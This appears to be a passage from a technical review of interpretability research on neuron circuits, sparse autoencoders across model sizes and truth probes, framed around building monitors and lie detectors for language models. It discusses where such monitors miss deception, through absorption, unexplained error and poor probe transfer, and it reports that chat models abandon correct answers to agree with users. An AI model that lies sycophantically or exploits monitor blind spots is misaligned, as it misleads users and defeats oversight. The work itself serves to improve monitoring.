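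The fourth reason is weaker evidence for readable neurons. A model with fewer components than neurons does not need superposition, but each component could still be spread across several neurons, as in the example of two features rotated by 45 degrees. Linsefors also limits the claim to well-trained models near full capacity. A model with spare capacity does not need to compress features.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, agree about the residual stream but assume that neurons are polysemantic. They point out that even perfect features would not solve the problem. If one feature writes the vector w and a later one reads along r, the connection between them has strength r·w, which is rarely zero in a crowded space, even for unrelated features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers had found many connections between features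 that were never active together across millions of tokens.

The distinction affects where to place a monitor. A probe on the residual stream is subject to this interference. A monitor that reads neurons directly avoids it at the point of reading, although the neurons' inputs come from the residual stream and so are still subject to it.

### Circuits built from neurons

A *circuit* is a small part of a network that accounts for one behaviour. Researchers often build circuits from SAE latents because they expect neurons to be too mixed to use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested that expectation on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

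After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs and kept the top k. They replaced all other activations with their averages and measured how much of the difference remained. They also averaged only the chosen neurons' activations to check that the preference disappeared.

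About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, which made the neuron circuits as sparse as circuits built from SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP block's *output*, after W₂ has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

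They then asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large estimated effect and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These neurons fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

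The 200 neurons for verb agreement are compatible with the 286,000 that Gemma 3 27B needs per token because the two tests differ. The verb-agreement circuit only has to preserve the choice between two verb forms, and the other neurons stay at their averages. The 23-model study sets the other neurons to zero and requires the model to predict all of the study's text almost as well as before. The verb-agreement test covers only one task, so it can't rule out that the circuit's neurons have other functions.

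Arora and colleagues found supporting results in Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters, but they did not set out to measure a trend with size. They suggest that architecture may matter, because gated MLPs could represent more features without losing sparsity, and mixtures of experts enforce sparsity directly. But they note that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

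### Which disagreements are about definitions

Cammarata and inneratom-ai reach opposite conclusions partly because they define "clean" differently. Cammarata calls a network clean if its neurons have understandable jobs, while in inneratom-ai's 23-model study, cleanness depends on the number of neurons needed per token. Gemma 3 27B could be clean in the first sense and still need 286,000 neurons per token, if each had one job. A falling share of neurons is also compatible with a rising number.

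The word "polysemantic" causes a similar problem. The John neuron has one meaning judged by its output, but at least two judged by its inputs. A neuron that responds to "iy" and "do it yourself" has two functions if we consider only its current behaviour, but one if we also count its history. A monitor's false alarms depend on the inputs, so the stricter definition, which counts the different inputs a neuron responds to now, is more useful for monitoring.

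Other disagreements are about facts. Linsefors contradicts Turner and colleagues on whether MLP neurons hold features in superposition. It is also an empirical question whether routing explains the selectivity of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the k-means check could help answer it. Another empirical question is whether weak activations matter enough that describing only the strong ones leaves out something important.

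For a monitor that has to work across model sizes, the most important open question is whether the 90% estimate holds in small language models. The results from image networks suggest that it could, with each neuron covering a broader concept. The near-zero selectivity scores of most neurons in Pythia suggest that it doesn't, though those scores are only a proxy. Answering the question would require applying the same labelling method, with the same threshold for weak activations, to every model in a family. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study that will test the 90% estimate.

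## Sparse autoencoders on models of different sizes

A researcher trains an SAE after the language model and decides how many latents it has and how many can be active at once, whereas neurons are part of the model itself. The result of a comparison across models can therefore change with the size of the SAE's dictionary as well as the size of the model. If the number of active latents is held fixed, SAEs explain less of the activations of larger models, but simpler methods also explain less of them. SAE results are weak evidence on whether larger models are more disentangled because they depend so much on the dictionary.

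### The training objective and the usual scores

SAE training usually minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × S(f),

where x is the activation, x̂ is the reconstruction, f is the list of latent activations, and S(f) is the sparsity penalty, which for the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs was the total strength of the active latents. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, instead penalise the number of active latents when it strays from a chosen target. A *TopK* SAE has no penalty. It keeps the k largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero.

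Researchers judge the result by three scores:

- *Sparsity* is the average number of latents active on a token, often written L0. In a TopK SAE it is k.
- *Reconstruction error* is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² divided by the variance of the activations. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation.
- *Loss recovered* measures how well the model still predicts text when x̂ replaces x. It is (L_zero − L_SAE)/(L_zero − L_model), where L_model is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the SAE in place, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace the activations.

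Loss recovered can make an SAE seem more accurate than it is. Suppose a model's normal loss is 2.0, and replacing its activations with zeros raises the loss to 12.0. An SAE whose reconstructions raise the loss to 2.2 recovers 98% of it, although an increase of 0.2 is large for a language model. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report that their SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute.

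### Larger models need larger dictionaries

In the best-known comparison across subject models, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4 and a series of smaller models with the same architecture and training setup, always five-sixths of the way through the network. With k fixed at 32, SAEs on larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added.

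Because the rates differ, no single number describes how many more latents a larger model needs. For GPT-4 with k = 32, their fitted formula gives approximately

error = 0.20 + c/n^0.16,

where n is the number of latents and c is a constant. To halve the part of the error above 0.20, the dictionary must grow about 70-fold. If the exponent for a smaller model were 0.20, it would need to grow only 32-fold. The gap between the two models therefore widens as the target error gets stricter.

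The result has at least two explanations. A larger model may represent more features, so a dictionary of a given size misses more of them. It may also have more features active on each token, so 32 latents cover a smaller share of them. Raising the dictionary size n would help in the first case, and raising the number of active latents k would help in the second, but the comparison held k fixed. Neither explanation implies that a larger model's features overlap more.

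Comparisons that don't fix k can show the opposite trend. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) examined three published SAEs, for Pythia 70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and found lower error on larger models. But the average latent was active on about 0.00026% of tokens in the Pythia SAE and 0.03% in the Gemma SAE, over a hundred times as often. The paper attributes the trend to this difference in sparsity.

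### Published suites and relative dictionary size

Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At four layers of each model, it has residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million latents, and target sparsities of 10, 50 and 150. The sparsities therefore match across models, but the dictionaries match only in absolute size. Relative to the model's width, they shrink as the model grows:

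| Latents in the dictionary | Per dimension, Gemma 3 270M | Per dimension, Gemma 3 1B | Per dimension, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 26 | 14 | 3 |
| 65,536 | 102 | 57 | 12 |
| 262,144 | 410 | 228 | 49 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,638 | 910 | 195 |

Within a row, the 27B model's dictionary has an eighth as many latents per dimension as the 270M model's. It would be fairer to compare the 1B model's smallest dictionary, which has 14 latents per dimension, with the 27B model's second-smallest, which has 12. McDougall and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between sparsity and error with the 1B model, where larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the error without much effect on how interpretable the latents were. This result doesn't show the effect of model size, because it comes from varying the dictionary within one model.

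*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) does span the suite. It tested whether written descriptions of latents still apply when a text changes language, script or wording, and found the same pattern at 1B, 12B and 27B. Every dictionary had 16,384 latents, so relative dictionary size fell from 14 to 3 as the models grew. The relatively smaller dictionaries could have offset a benefit of model size.

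*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) comes closer to a matched design. Its dictionaries for dense models from 1.7 to 27 billion parameters all have 16 latents per dimension, with k set to 50 or 100. But the team built the suite for uses such as steering and classifying toxic text, not for comparing model sizes. The 27B model is also the only one tuned to follow instructions, so the models differ in more than size.

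Varying both model size and dictionary size can separate their effects. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) does this to test an SAE that selects latents by the angle between each direction and the activation. It measures how much this method improves probes that read a single latent, an improvement that had seemed to depend on dictionary size. The researchers trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 16 latents per dimension on each of three Qwen3 models, which have 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Averaged over dictionary sizes, the improvement was 5.3%, 11.7% and 9.2% for the three models. Averaged over models, it was 9.4%, 8.9% and 7.9% for the three dictionary sizes, which is within the noise between training runs. The improvement therefore depended on the model but not on dictionary size. The experiment compares two types of SAE, so it can't show which model is more disentangled, but the same nine combinations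 could be used to study that.

### A matched comparison

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs with the same recipe on ten models, including four sizes of Pythia and two sizes of Gemma 2. Each SAE had 4 latents per dimension and k = 64, and was trained on activations from the middle of the network.

They also found a flaw in the usual error score. Many language models produce a few enormous values, called *massive activations*, often on the first token of a text. These can make a single direction account for up to 99.9% of the variance. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so if w is its share of the variance,

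total error ≈ (1 − w) × error in all other directions.

In Qwen 2.5 7B, w is 99.89%, so the other directions hold only 0.11% of the variance. The SAE left 33% of the variance in those directions unexplained, but its total error was only 0.04%.

Total error can hide a trend with model size. Across four Pythia models, from smallest to largest, total error was 2.0%, 1.0%, 0.9% and 1.3%, so the larger models appear to improve on the smallest. But error outside the dominant direction rose with size, from 11% to 15%, 23% and 28%. Total error hid this rise because the dominant direction accounted for 82% of the variance in the smallest model and over 90% in the others.

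The rise agrees with the GPT-4 result, but comparing it with a simpler method changes how we interpret it. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most and is not designed to find features. Delisle and Tan reconstructed the activations from 64 of these directions, using either the same 64 for every token ("fixed") or the best 64 for each token ("adaptive"). The table gives the error outside the dominant direction on a shared sample of text, and the last two columns divide the SAE's error by that of PCA.

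| Model | Width | SAE error | Fixed PCA error | Adaptive PCA error | SAE ÷ fixed | SAE ÷ adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 11.6% | 33.6% | 21.1% | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 15.1% | 43.9% | 30.4% | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 22.9% | 66.0% | 52.8% | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 28.2% | 74.5% | 63.9% | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 20.7% | 52.3% | 42.6% | 0.40 | 0.49 |
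| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 21.0% | 52.2% | 43.5% | 0.40 | 0.48 |

In Pythia, the SAE's error more than doubles with size, but so does the error of fixed PCA, and their ratio hardly changes. Compared with adaptive PCA, the SAE does better in the two larger models. Activations in larger Pythia models vary in more directions, so any 64 numbers capture less of the variation. This probably explains most of the rise in SAE error, rather than a worse fit between the model and a sparse dictionary. In Gemma 2, neither the error nor the ratios change much.

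The match between the Pythia models is also inexact. Every SAE was trained on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, although the largest had eight times as many latents as the smallest. In Pythia 70M, 98% of the latents were active on more than about one token in a thousand, compared with 56% in Pythia 6.9B. This left 3.9 frequently active latents per dimension in the smaller model and 2.2 in the larger one. Longer training might have lowered the larger SAE's error.

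Replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction makes its predictions worse, but the size of the effect shows no steady trend as models grow. Loss rose by 0.18, 0.16, 0.11 and 0.24 in the four Pythia models, from smallest to largest. In Gemma 2, it rose by 0.09 at 2B and 0.08 at 9B.

### Unexplained error

Interpretability researchers call the part of the activations that SAEs fail to explain *dark matter*. Only some of it comes from dictionaries that are too small. In the GPT-4 formula, an error of 0.20 would remain at k = 32 however many latents the SAE had, and raising k to 128 would lower it only to 0.18. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain some unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress.

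However, much of the error is systematic. Delisle and Tan cite Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), who found that a linear function of the original activation can predict much of what the SAE leaves out. A probe on the activations could therefore use information that a monitor built from latents would miss. The size of the error alone doesn't show how serious this is. Even an SAE that explains 90% of the variance could completely omit a rare feature such as deception, because rare features contribute little variance.

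### Splitting and absorption

Changing only the size of an SAE's dictionary can make the same model look more or less disentangled. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In a dictionary of about 4,000 latents for Google's gemini-embedding-2, one latent responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the robots of the *Transformers* films. The largest dictionary had separate latents for these. A researcher who studied only the smaller dictionary might have concluded that the embedding model mixes the three topics.

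*Splitting* occurs when several narrower latents replace a broad one as the dictionary grows. *Absorption* is harder to notice because the broad latent remains but stops activating on cases that now have their own latents. The table groups words by how they begin and shows the share of each group that activated the latent for words starting with "a".

| Dictionary size | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
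| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |

The larger dictionary had new latents for "ab-", "ap-" and "as-". The direction of the "ab-" latent was roughly 0.85 times a direction for "ab-" plus 0.36 times a direction for "a-". Because this latent represented both the specific property and the general one, the SAE could describe "absent" with one active latent instead of two. When only k latents can be active, this allows another latent to be used.

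Absorption can cause a monitor to miss the cases it should detect most easily. If a large dictionary has one latent for deception in general and another for flattering lies, the general latent may not activate on flattering lies. A researcher who moved from a small model with a small dictionary to a large model with a large one might attribute misses caused by the larger dictionary to the larger model.

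Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 Small and looked for the single latent that best predicted each of 61 labelled properties, such as sentiment. SAEs with more latents generally gave better predictions, and removing a latent affected fewer output tokens. Because the language model was the same throughout, these gains came from the SAE. If two language models were studied with dictionaries of different sizes, an equal gain would therefore not be evidence that the larger model's features are more disentangled.

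### Baselines with nothing to find

A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well without finding any features. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an SAE with infinitely many latents, one for every direction, and only one active at a time. It reconstructs every activation perfectly, but studying its latents would not show how the model organises information. The same problem occurred in practice with the SAEs that scored well even though their directions had barely moved from random starting values.

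Researchers can test how much an explanation score depends on what the subject model has learned by training an SAE on a copy of the model with random weights. The copy has learned nothing about language, but its residual stream still contains a random vector for the current token. An SAE can find these vectors and produce latents that each respond to one token, which a language model could easily describe. High explanation scores could therefore come from latents that only identify the current token.

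Comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) across model sizes requires a baseline score from a copy of each model with random weights, because random networks of different widths may also score differently. Suppose SAEs scored 0.70 on a small model and 0.80 on a large one, but 0.60 and 0.75 on their random copies. The gain from training would have fallen from 0.10 to 0.05 even though the score rose.

### Do repeated runs find the same latents?

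If latents correspond to features of the model, SAEs trained from different random starting values should learn the same latents. When Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs, according to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026).

That figure can vary with the dictionary and training set-up, even between similar models. Delisle and Tan used a different dictionary and set-up on the closely related Llama 3.1 8B and found that 66% of latents were shared. They counted a latent as shared if its direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with some direction in the other dictionary. Lim and colleagues used the same threshold on Pythia 70M but required a match in both of two other runs to count a latent as stable. After training on a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable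 with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and 3% with k = 256. With k = 64, they could classify most latents as stable or unstable, and the stable share of these rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

The type of SAE also has a large effect on consistency across runs. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), five types with about 32 active latents on Pythia 160M had consistency scores between 0.71 and 0.90. The most consistent type, which used a ReLU and a penalty on activation strength, reconstructed the activations least accurately.

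With their recipe held fixed, Delisle and Tan found the following rates of sharing:

- Pythia: 47% at 70M, 49% at 160M, 63% at 1.4B and 62% at 6.9B.
- Gemma 2: 58% at both 2B and 9B.
- Llama 3.1: 66% at 8B and 56% at 70B, the latter from only two runs.

Sharing rises with size in Pythia, is flat in Gemma 2 and falls in Llama 3.1. Changing the type of SAE affected sharing more than model size did in any of these families. On Pythia 160M, replacing TopK with a ReLU and a penalty on activation strength raised sharing from 49% to 78%. The Pythia figures include only frequently active latents, which made up a much smaller part of the dictionary in the largest model. If rarely active latents are less stable, leaving them out would raise the largest model's figure most.

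Lim and colleagues then tested whether they could predict from one run which latents would reappear in others. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Matching latents in different runs also responded to the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so their directions were not just close by chance. Low overlap within a dictionary therefore does not show that its latents are real.

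The same predictors worked across model sizes. A classifier trained on six statistics from Pythia 70M alone predicted which latents were stable with an AUROC of 0.85 in Pythia 160M and 0.82 in Pythia 410M. Classifiers trained on the larger models scored at most 0.01 higher. This suggests that similar latents are stable in small and large Pythia models, though it doesn't show that a latent in one has a counterpart in the other.

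### A growing set of stable features

Splitting and instability suggest that there may be no correct dictionary to find. Peng and colleagues argue that there is one, and that each SAE recovers part of it. Their theory assumes that every activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed list. Let pᵢ be the share of texts that contain feature i, and let T(m) be the total of these shares for all features beyond the m most common. They prove that a well-trained SAE with m latents and suitable sparsity recovers every feature for which

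pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where C is a constant. The proof also requires that no feature always occurs together with another, although they extend part of the result to broad features and their subtypes. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the SAE recovers the common features first and then steadily rarer ones. The guarantee is modest. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², a dictionary 32 times as large is guaranteed to recover only about 6 times as many features, though their simulations recovered far more than the minimum.

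They tested three predictions of the theory on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using the same cosine threshold of 0.7:

- *Features in a small dictionary should remain in every larger one.* About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger dictionaries, up to 131,072 latents.
- *SAEs trained on different text should share features.* Between 26% and 59% of directions matched. For PCA, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%.
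- *Broad features that disappear through splitting should return in large enough dictionaries.* For words beginning with "a", the best latent got worse as the dictionary grew and then improved again. On average, latents identified places, species and word beginnings best in the two largest dictionaries.

The dip for words beginning with "a" disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest one. This fits the explanation that absorption lets a dictionary use fewer active latents, and it suggests that splitting may result mainly from setting k, the number of active latents, too low. The largest Gemini dictionary also contained broad and narrow latents, such as one for food, one for potatoes and one for hash browns.

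These results are compatible with the 30% figure for Llama 3 8B, which lies within the range that Peng and colleagues found for SAEs trained on different text. That figure is low for a complete list of a model's features but far above the 1% typical of PCA. A dictionary could have a stable core of common features and others that change, and Peng and colleagues did find that more common features were more likely to persist.

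However, the tests leave most of the largest dictionary's 131,072 directions unexamined. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900, or 2% of that total. A cosine of 0.7 is also a loose standard, since it allows an angle of 45 degrees. The "cat" and "happy" directions used earlier to illustrate overlap have a cosine of 0.8 and would count as the same feature. The loose standard is less worrying because matching latents by their activations instead gave similar persistence, 60% and 66%.

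Peng and colleagues' theory suggests a reason larger models need larger dictionaries, although they did not vary the size of the subject model. If a larger model represents more rare features, T(m) is larger for the same m, and fewer features exceed the threshold. An SAE of the same size would then recover a smaller share of the larger model's features, even if they were as cleanly separated as those of a small model.

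### GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B

Two models in Delisle and Tan's data show how easily an SAE result can look like an effect of size. They ranked the latents in each SAE by how much removing one raised the model's loss, then checked what share of the top 50 reappeared in another run. The share was 5.5% for GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and 92% for Gemma 2 9B. From these two figures alone, a reader might conclude that large models have far better-defined features.

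Massive activations explain most of the difference. Let v be the dominant direction and u any direction at right angles to it. An SAE can rebuild v from two latents whose directions are

v cos θ + u sin θ and v cos θ − u sin θ,

because the parts along u cancel. Removing one latent breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so both latents rank as important. But any u would do, and every run can choose a different one. In GPT-2 Small, about 65 latents shared the job of rebuilding v, and they filled most of the top 50.

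Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. The last column shows the effect.

| Model | Dominant direction's share of variance | Top 50 shared | Top 50 shared, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 97% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Pythia 70M | 82% | 47.5% | 81% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 96% | 4% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78% | 87% | 93.5% |
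| Gemma 2 9B | 69% | 92% | 94.5% |

Removing the direction shrank the gap between GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B from 86 points to 22. For GPT-2 Small, excluding the first token of each text from the ranking raised sharing to 70% without any change to the SAE. The remaining gap could be due to size, but the two models also differ in architecture, training data and vocabulary.

Within Pythia, uncorrected sharing falls with model size, from 47.5% in the smallest model to 4% in the largest, while corrected sharing rises from 81% to 83%, 92% and 95.5%. This rise is the clearest sign in these experiments that SAEs recover more reproducible latents from larger models. The evidence is still limited, because the top 50 latents are 2.5% of the frequently active latents in the smallest model but only 0.5% in the largest, and the very top of a corrected ranking tends to be the most reproducible part. In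 Gemma 2, where both models are fairly large, the corrected figure rises by just one percentage point.

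## How cleanly true and false statements separate in larger models

Unlike SAEs, probes test for a chosen concept. Researchers have studied truth more than most such concepts, and a lie detector would depend on it. In larger models, true and false statements generally separate more cleanly, and truth probes trained on one topic work better on others. But larger models also know more facts, so cleaner separation could reflect knowledge instead of disentanglement. Existing experiments give some evidence for both explanations, but none fully distinguishes between them.

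### The 2023 experiments on LLaMA-2

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used templates to build simple true and false statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and which of two numbers is larger. They also made versions with "not" and joined pairs of statements with "and" or "or". They chose facts the models very probably knew, because they wanted to study how models represent truth rather than how much they know.

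To find where a model represents whether a statement is true, "The Geometry of Truth" swapped activations between a prompt stating that Chicago is in Canada and one stating that Toronto is in Canada. Swaps at the end of the sentence strongly affected whether the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the paper recorded activations at the full stop.

They then projected the activations onto the two directions of greatest variation. For statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", the three models differed:

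- In the 7B model, statements clustered by surface properties, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".
- In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but the "larger" and "smaller" statements did so in opposite directions.
- In the 70B model, both kinds of statement separated along a common direction.

Probes also transferred better between topics in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark concluded that small models represent surface properties of a text, while larger ones also represent more general properties, potentially including truth.

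### Why transfer between topics is better evidence

A probe can be accurate on one topic by detecting any property that accompanies truth in that topic. For example, "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, so a probe trained on statements about cities could detect association instead of truth. It would then label "Paris is not in France" as true. Because it would get every negated statement backwards, its AUROC on them would be 0, rather than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

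In a simple model of when a probe transfers, truth shifts the activation by T or −T along one direction, and association shifts it by A or −A along a perpendicular one.

| Statements | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | (T, A) | (−T, −A) |
| Negated | (T, −A) | (−T, A) |

A probe that takes the difference between the averages for true and false affirmative statements points along (T, A). It reads T² − A² on true negated statements and A² − T² on false ones, so it transfers only if T is larger than A. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions is

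(T² − A²) / (T² + A²).

Suppose the direction separating true from false statements is (T, A), where T is the strength of truth and A is the strength of an association that correlates with it. If the association reverses for the opposite statements, their direction is (T, −A). The cosine similarity between the two directions is close to −1 if association dominates, 0 if the two are equally strong, and close to 1 if truth dominates. For number comparisons, the association could be the property "the first number is larger". The opposite directions in the 13B model therefore show only that another feature was stronger than truth, not that the model lacked a truth feature. Training on statements and their opposites removes the problem because the average of (T, A) and (T, −A) is (T, 0). Marks and Tegmark found that such training improved transfer.

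They also checked whether the probes were detecting likely text instead of truth. For negated Spanish translations, the truth of a statement had a correlation of −0.89 with the probability the 70B model assigned to it, and probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind. But a probe that transfers between topics could still be detecting a property that accompanies truth in every topic, such as being commonly believed.

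Finally, they added truth directions to the model's activations for false statements about Spanish words, and subtracted them for true ones. A score of 0 means the model's answers didn't change, and 1 means it became as confident that false statements were true as it normally was for true ones, or the reverse. A direction learned from number comparisons scored 0.26 on false statements and 0.53 on true ones in the 13B model, and 0.66 and 1.03 in the 70B model. A direction learned from statements about cities and their negations scored about the same in both models, with 0.85 and 0.97 in the 13B model and 0.81 and 0.95 in the 70B model. The benefit of size therefore depended on the topic used to find the direction.

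### Negation in newer models

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements from six topics and tested them on negations of the same facts. The probes transferred on none of the six topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. Because training and testing used the same facts, missing knowledge is a less likely explanation for the failures. But the bar for success was low, since any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, counted. Llama 3.1 8B also did as well as the larger Llama 2 13B, so something other than size mattered too.

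How cleanly true and false statements separate also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on them, but in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on their negations was close to 0, meaning it almost always scored false negations above true ones. In the middle layers, the probe began to transfer well to negations. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance, and one that doesn't reverse accounted for about 10%. By layer 12, each accounted for about 33%.

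Bao and colleagues used layers 12 and 13 for their 8B models, so they may have measured truth before these models had finished separating it from negation. Comparing models at one layer each can make a model look more entangled when it just finishes separating the two at a later layer.

Even a very small model can have a direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found that in Qwen2.5 1.5B, a direction learned from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on other affirmative statements but 0.08 on negated ones. A direction that combined both kinds scored 0.95 on the negated ones. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415, which in the simple model above means the competing feature was about 1.6 times as strong as truth. A larger model might therefore strengthen a truth feature that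 smaller models already have.

### One truth direction or several

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together detected every kind of falsehood, including sycophantic lies. A shared direction may therefore exist even when a probe fails to transfer, because training on one kind of truth may not find it.

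Model size made little difference to this failure. In the 8B and 70B Llama base models, which had not been trained as chat assistants, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, the scores fell to 0.59 and 0.62. A monitor developed on a small base model could therefore lose accuracy on a large chat model because of the chat training.

The angle between two probes is also a poor guide to whether they detect the same thing. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most pairs of truth probes had cosines below 0.5, and concluded that different tasks use different truth directions. Ying and colleagues instead weighted the cosine by Σ, the covariance of the activations on the test data:

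w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)).

The cosine between two probes, weighted by the covariance of the activations, equals the correlation between the probes' readings. Suppose the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activations have variance 1 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, but the readings correlate at 0.83 because the probes disagree only in the dimension where the activations barely vary. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

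Probes trained on simple statements can still transfer poorly to harder ones. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country. On lists of five cities, its AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. They tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, asked models whether simple statements were true and searched for up to five mutually perpendicular truth directions that each affect the answers. They then removed random mixtures of these directions from the activations and measured how often a correct answer became wrong. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched.

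| Model | One direction | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |

The models answered nearly all the statements correctly before the intervention, so differences in knowledge probably don't explain this result. The larger models had more directions that could change their answers, which doesn't fit the idea that truth becomes concentrated in one clean direction as models grow. But the search rewarded any direction that changed "Yes" to "No" without disturbing unrelated text, so some of the directions may control the choice of answer instead of representing truth.

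### How a truth direction forms during training

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model trained only to predict text might represent truth. True statements tend to cluster together, as do false ones. In a collection of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that recognises one falsehood can therefore better predict what follows.

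A one-layer transformer trained on artificial sequences of two facts, either both correct or both random, learned in two phases. Within 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts, but it predicted the correct second fact just as confidently after a false first fact as after a true one. At around 7,500 batches, true and false sequences became linearly separable, and at about the same time the model became less confident after a false first fact.

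In this network, when the fact the layer has memorised matches the one in the text, their contributions largely cancel and leave a shorter vector. The network then rescales every vector to the same length, so a component they all share ends up larger in the shorter ones. For example, if the vectors have length 1.25 for true sequences and 2 for false ones, and both contain the same component of length 1, rescaling them to length 1 changes that component to 0.8 for true sequences and 0.5 for false ones. A linear probe can use this difference to separate them.

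Ravfogel and colleagues also followed Pythia 6.9B through training. They measured how often it completed facts correctly and how well a probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

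The two phases overlapped much more in Pythia than in the small network, and the researchers found no evidence that rescaling produces the separation there. The model's size never changed, so training alone can make true and false statements much easier to separate. The model's knowledge and the geometry of its representations may both have improved during training, so the experiment can't show which one mattered.

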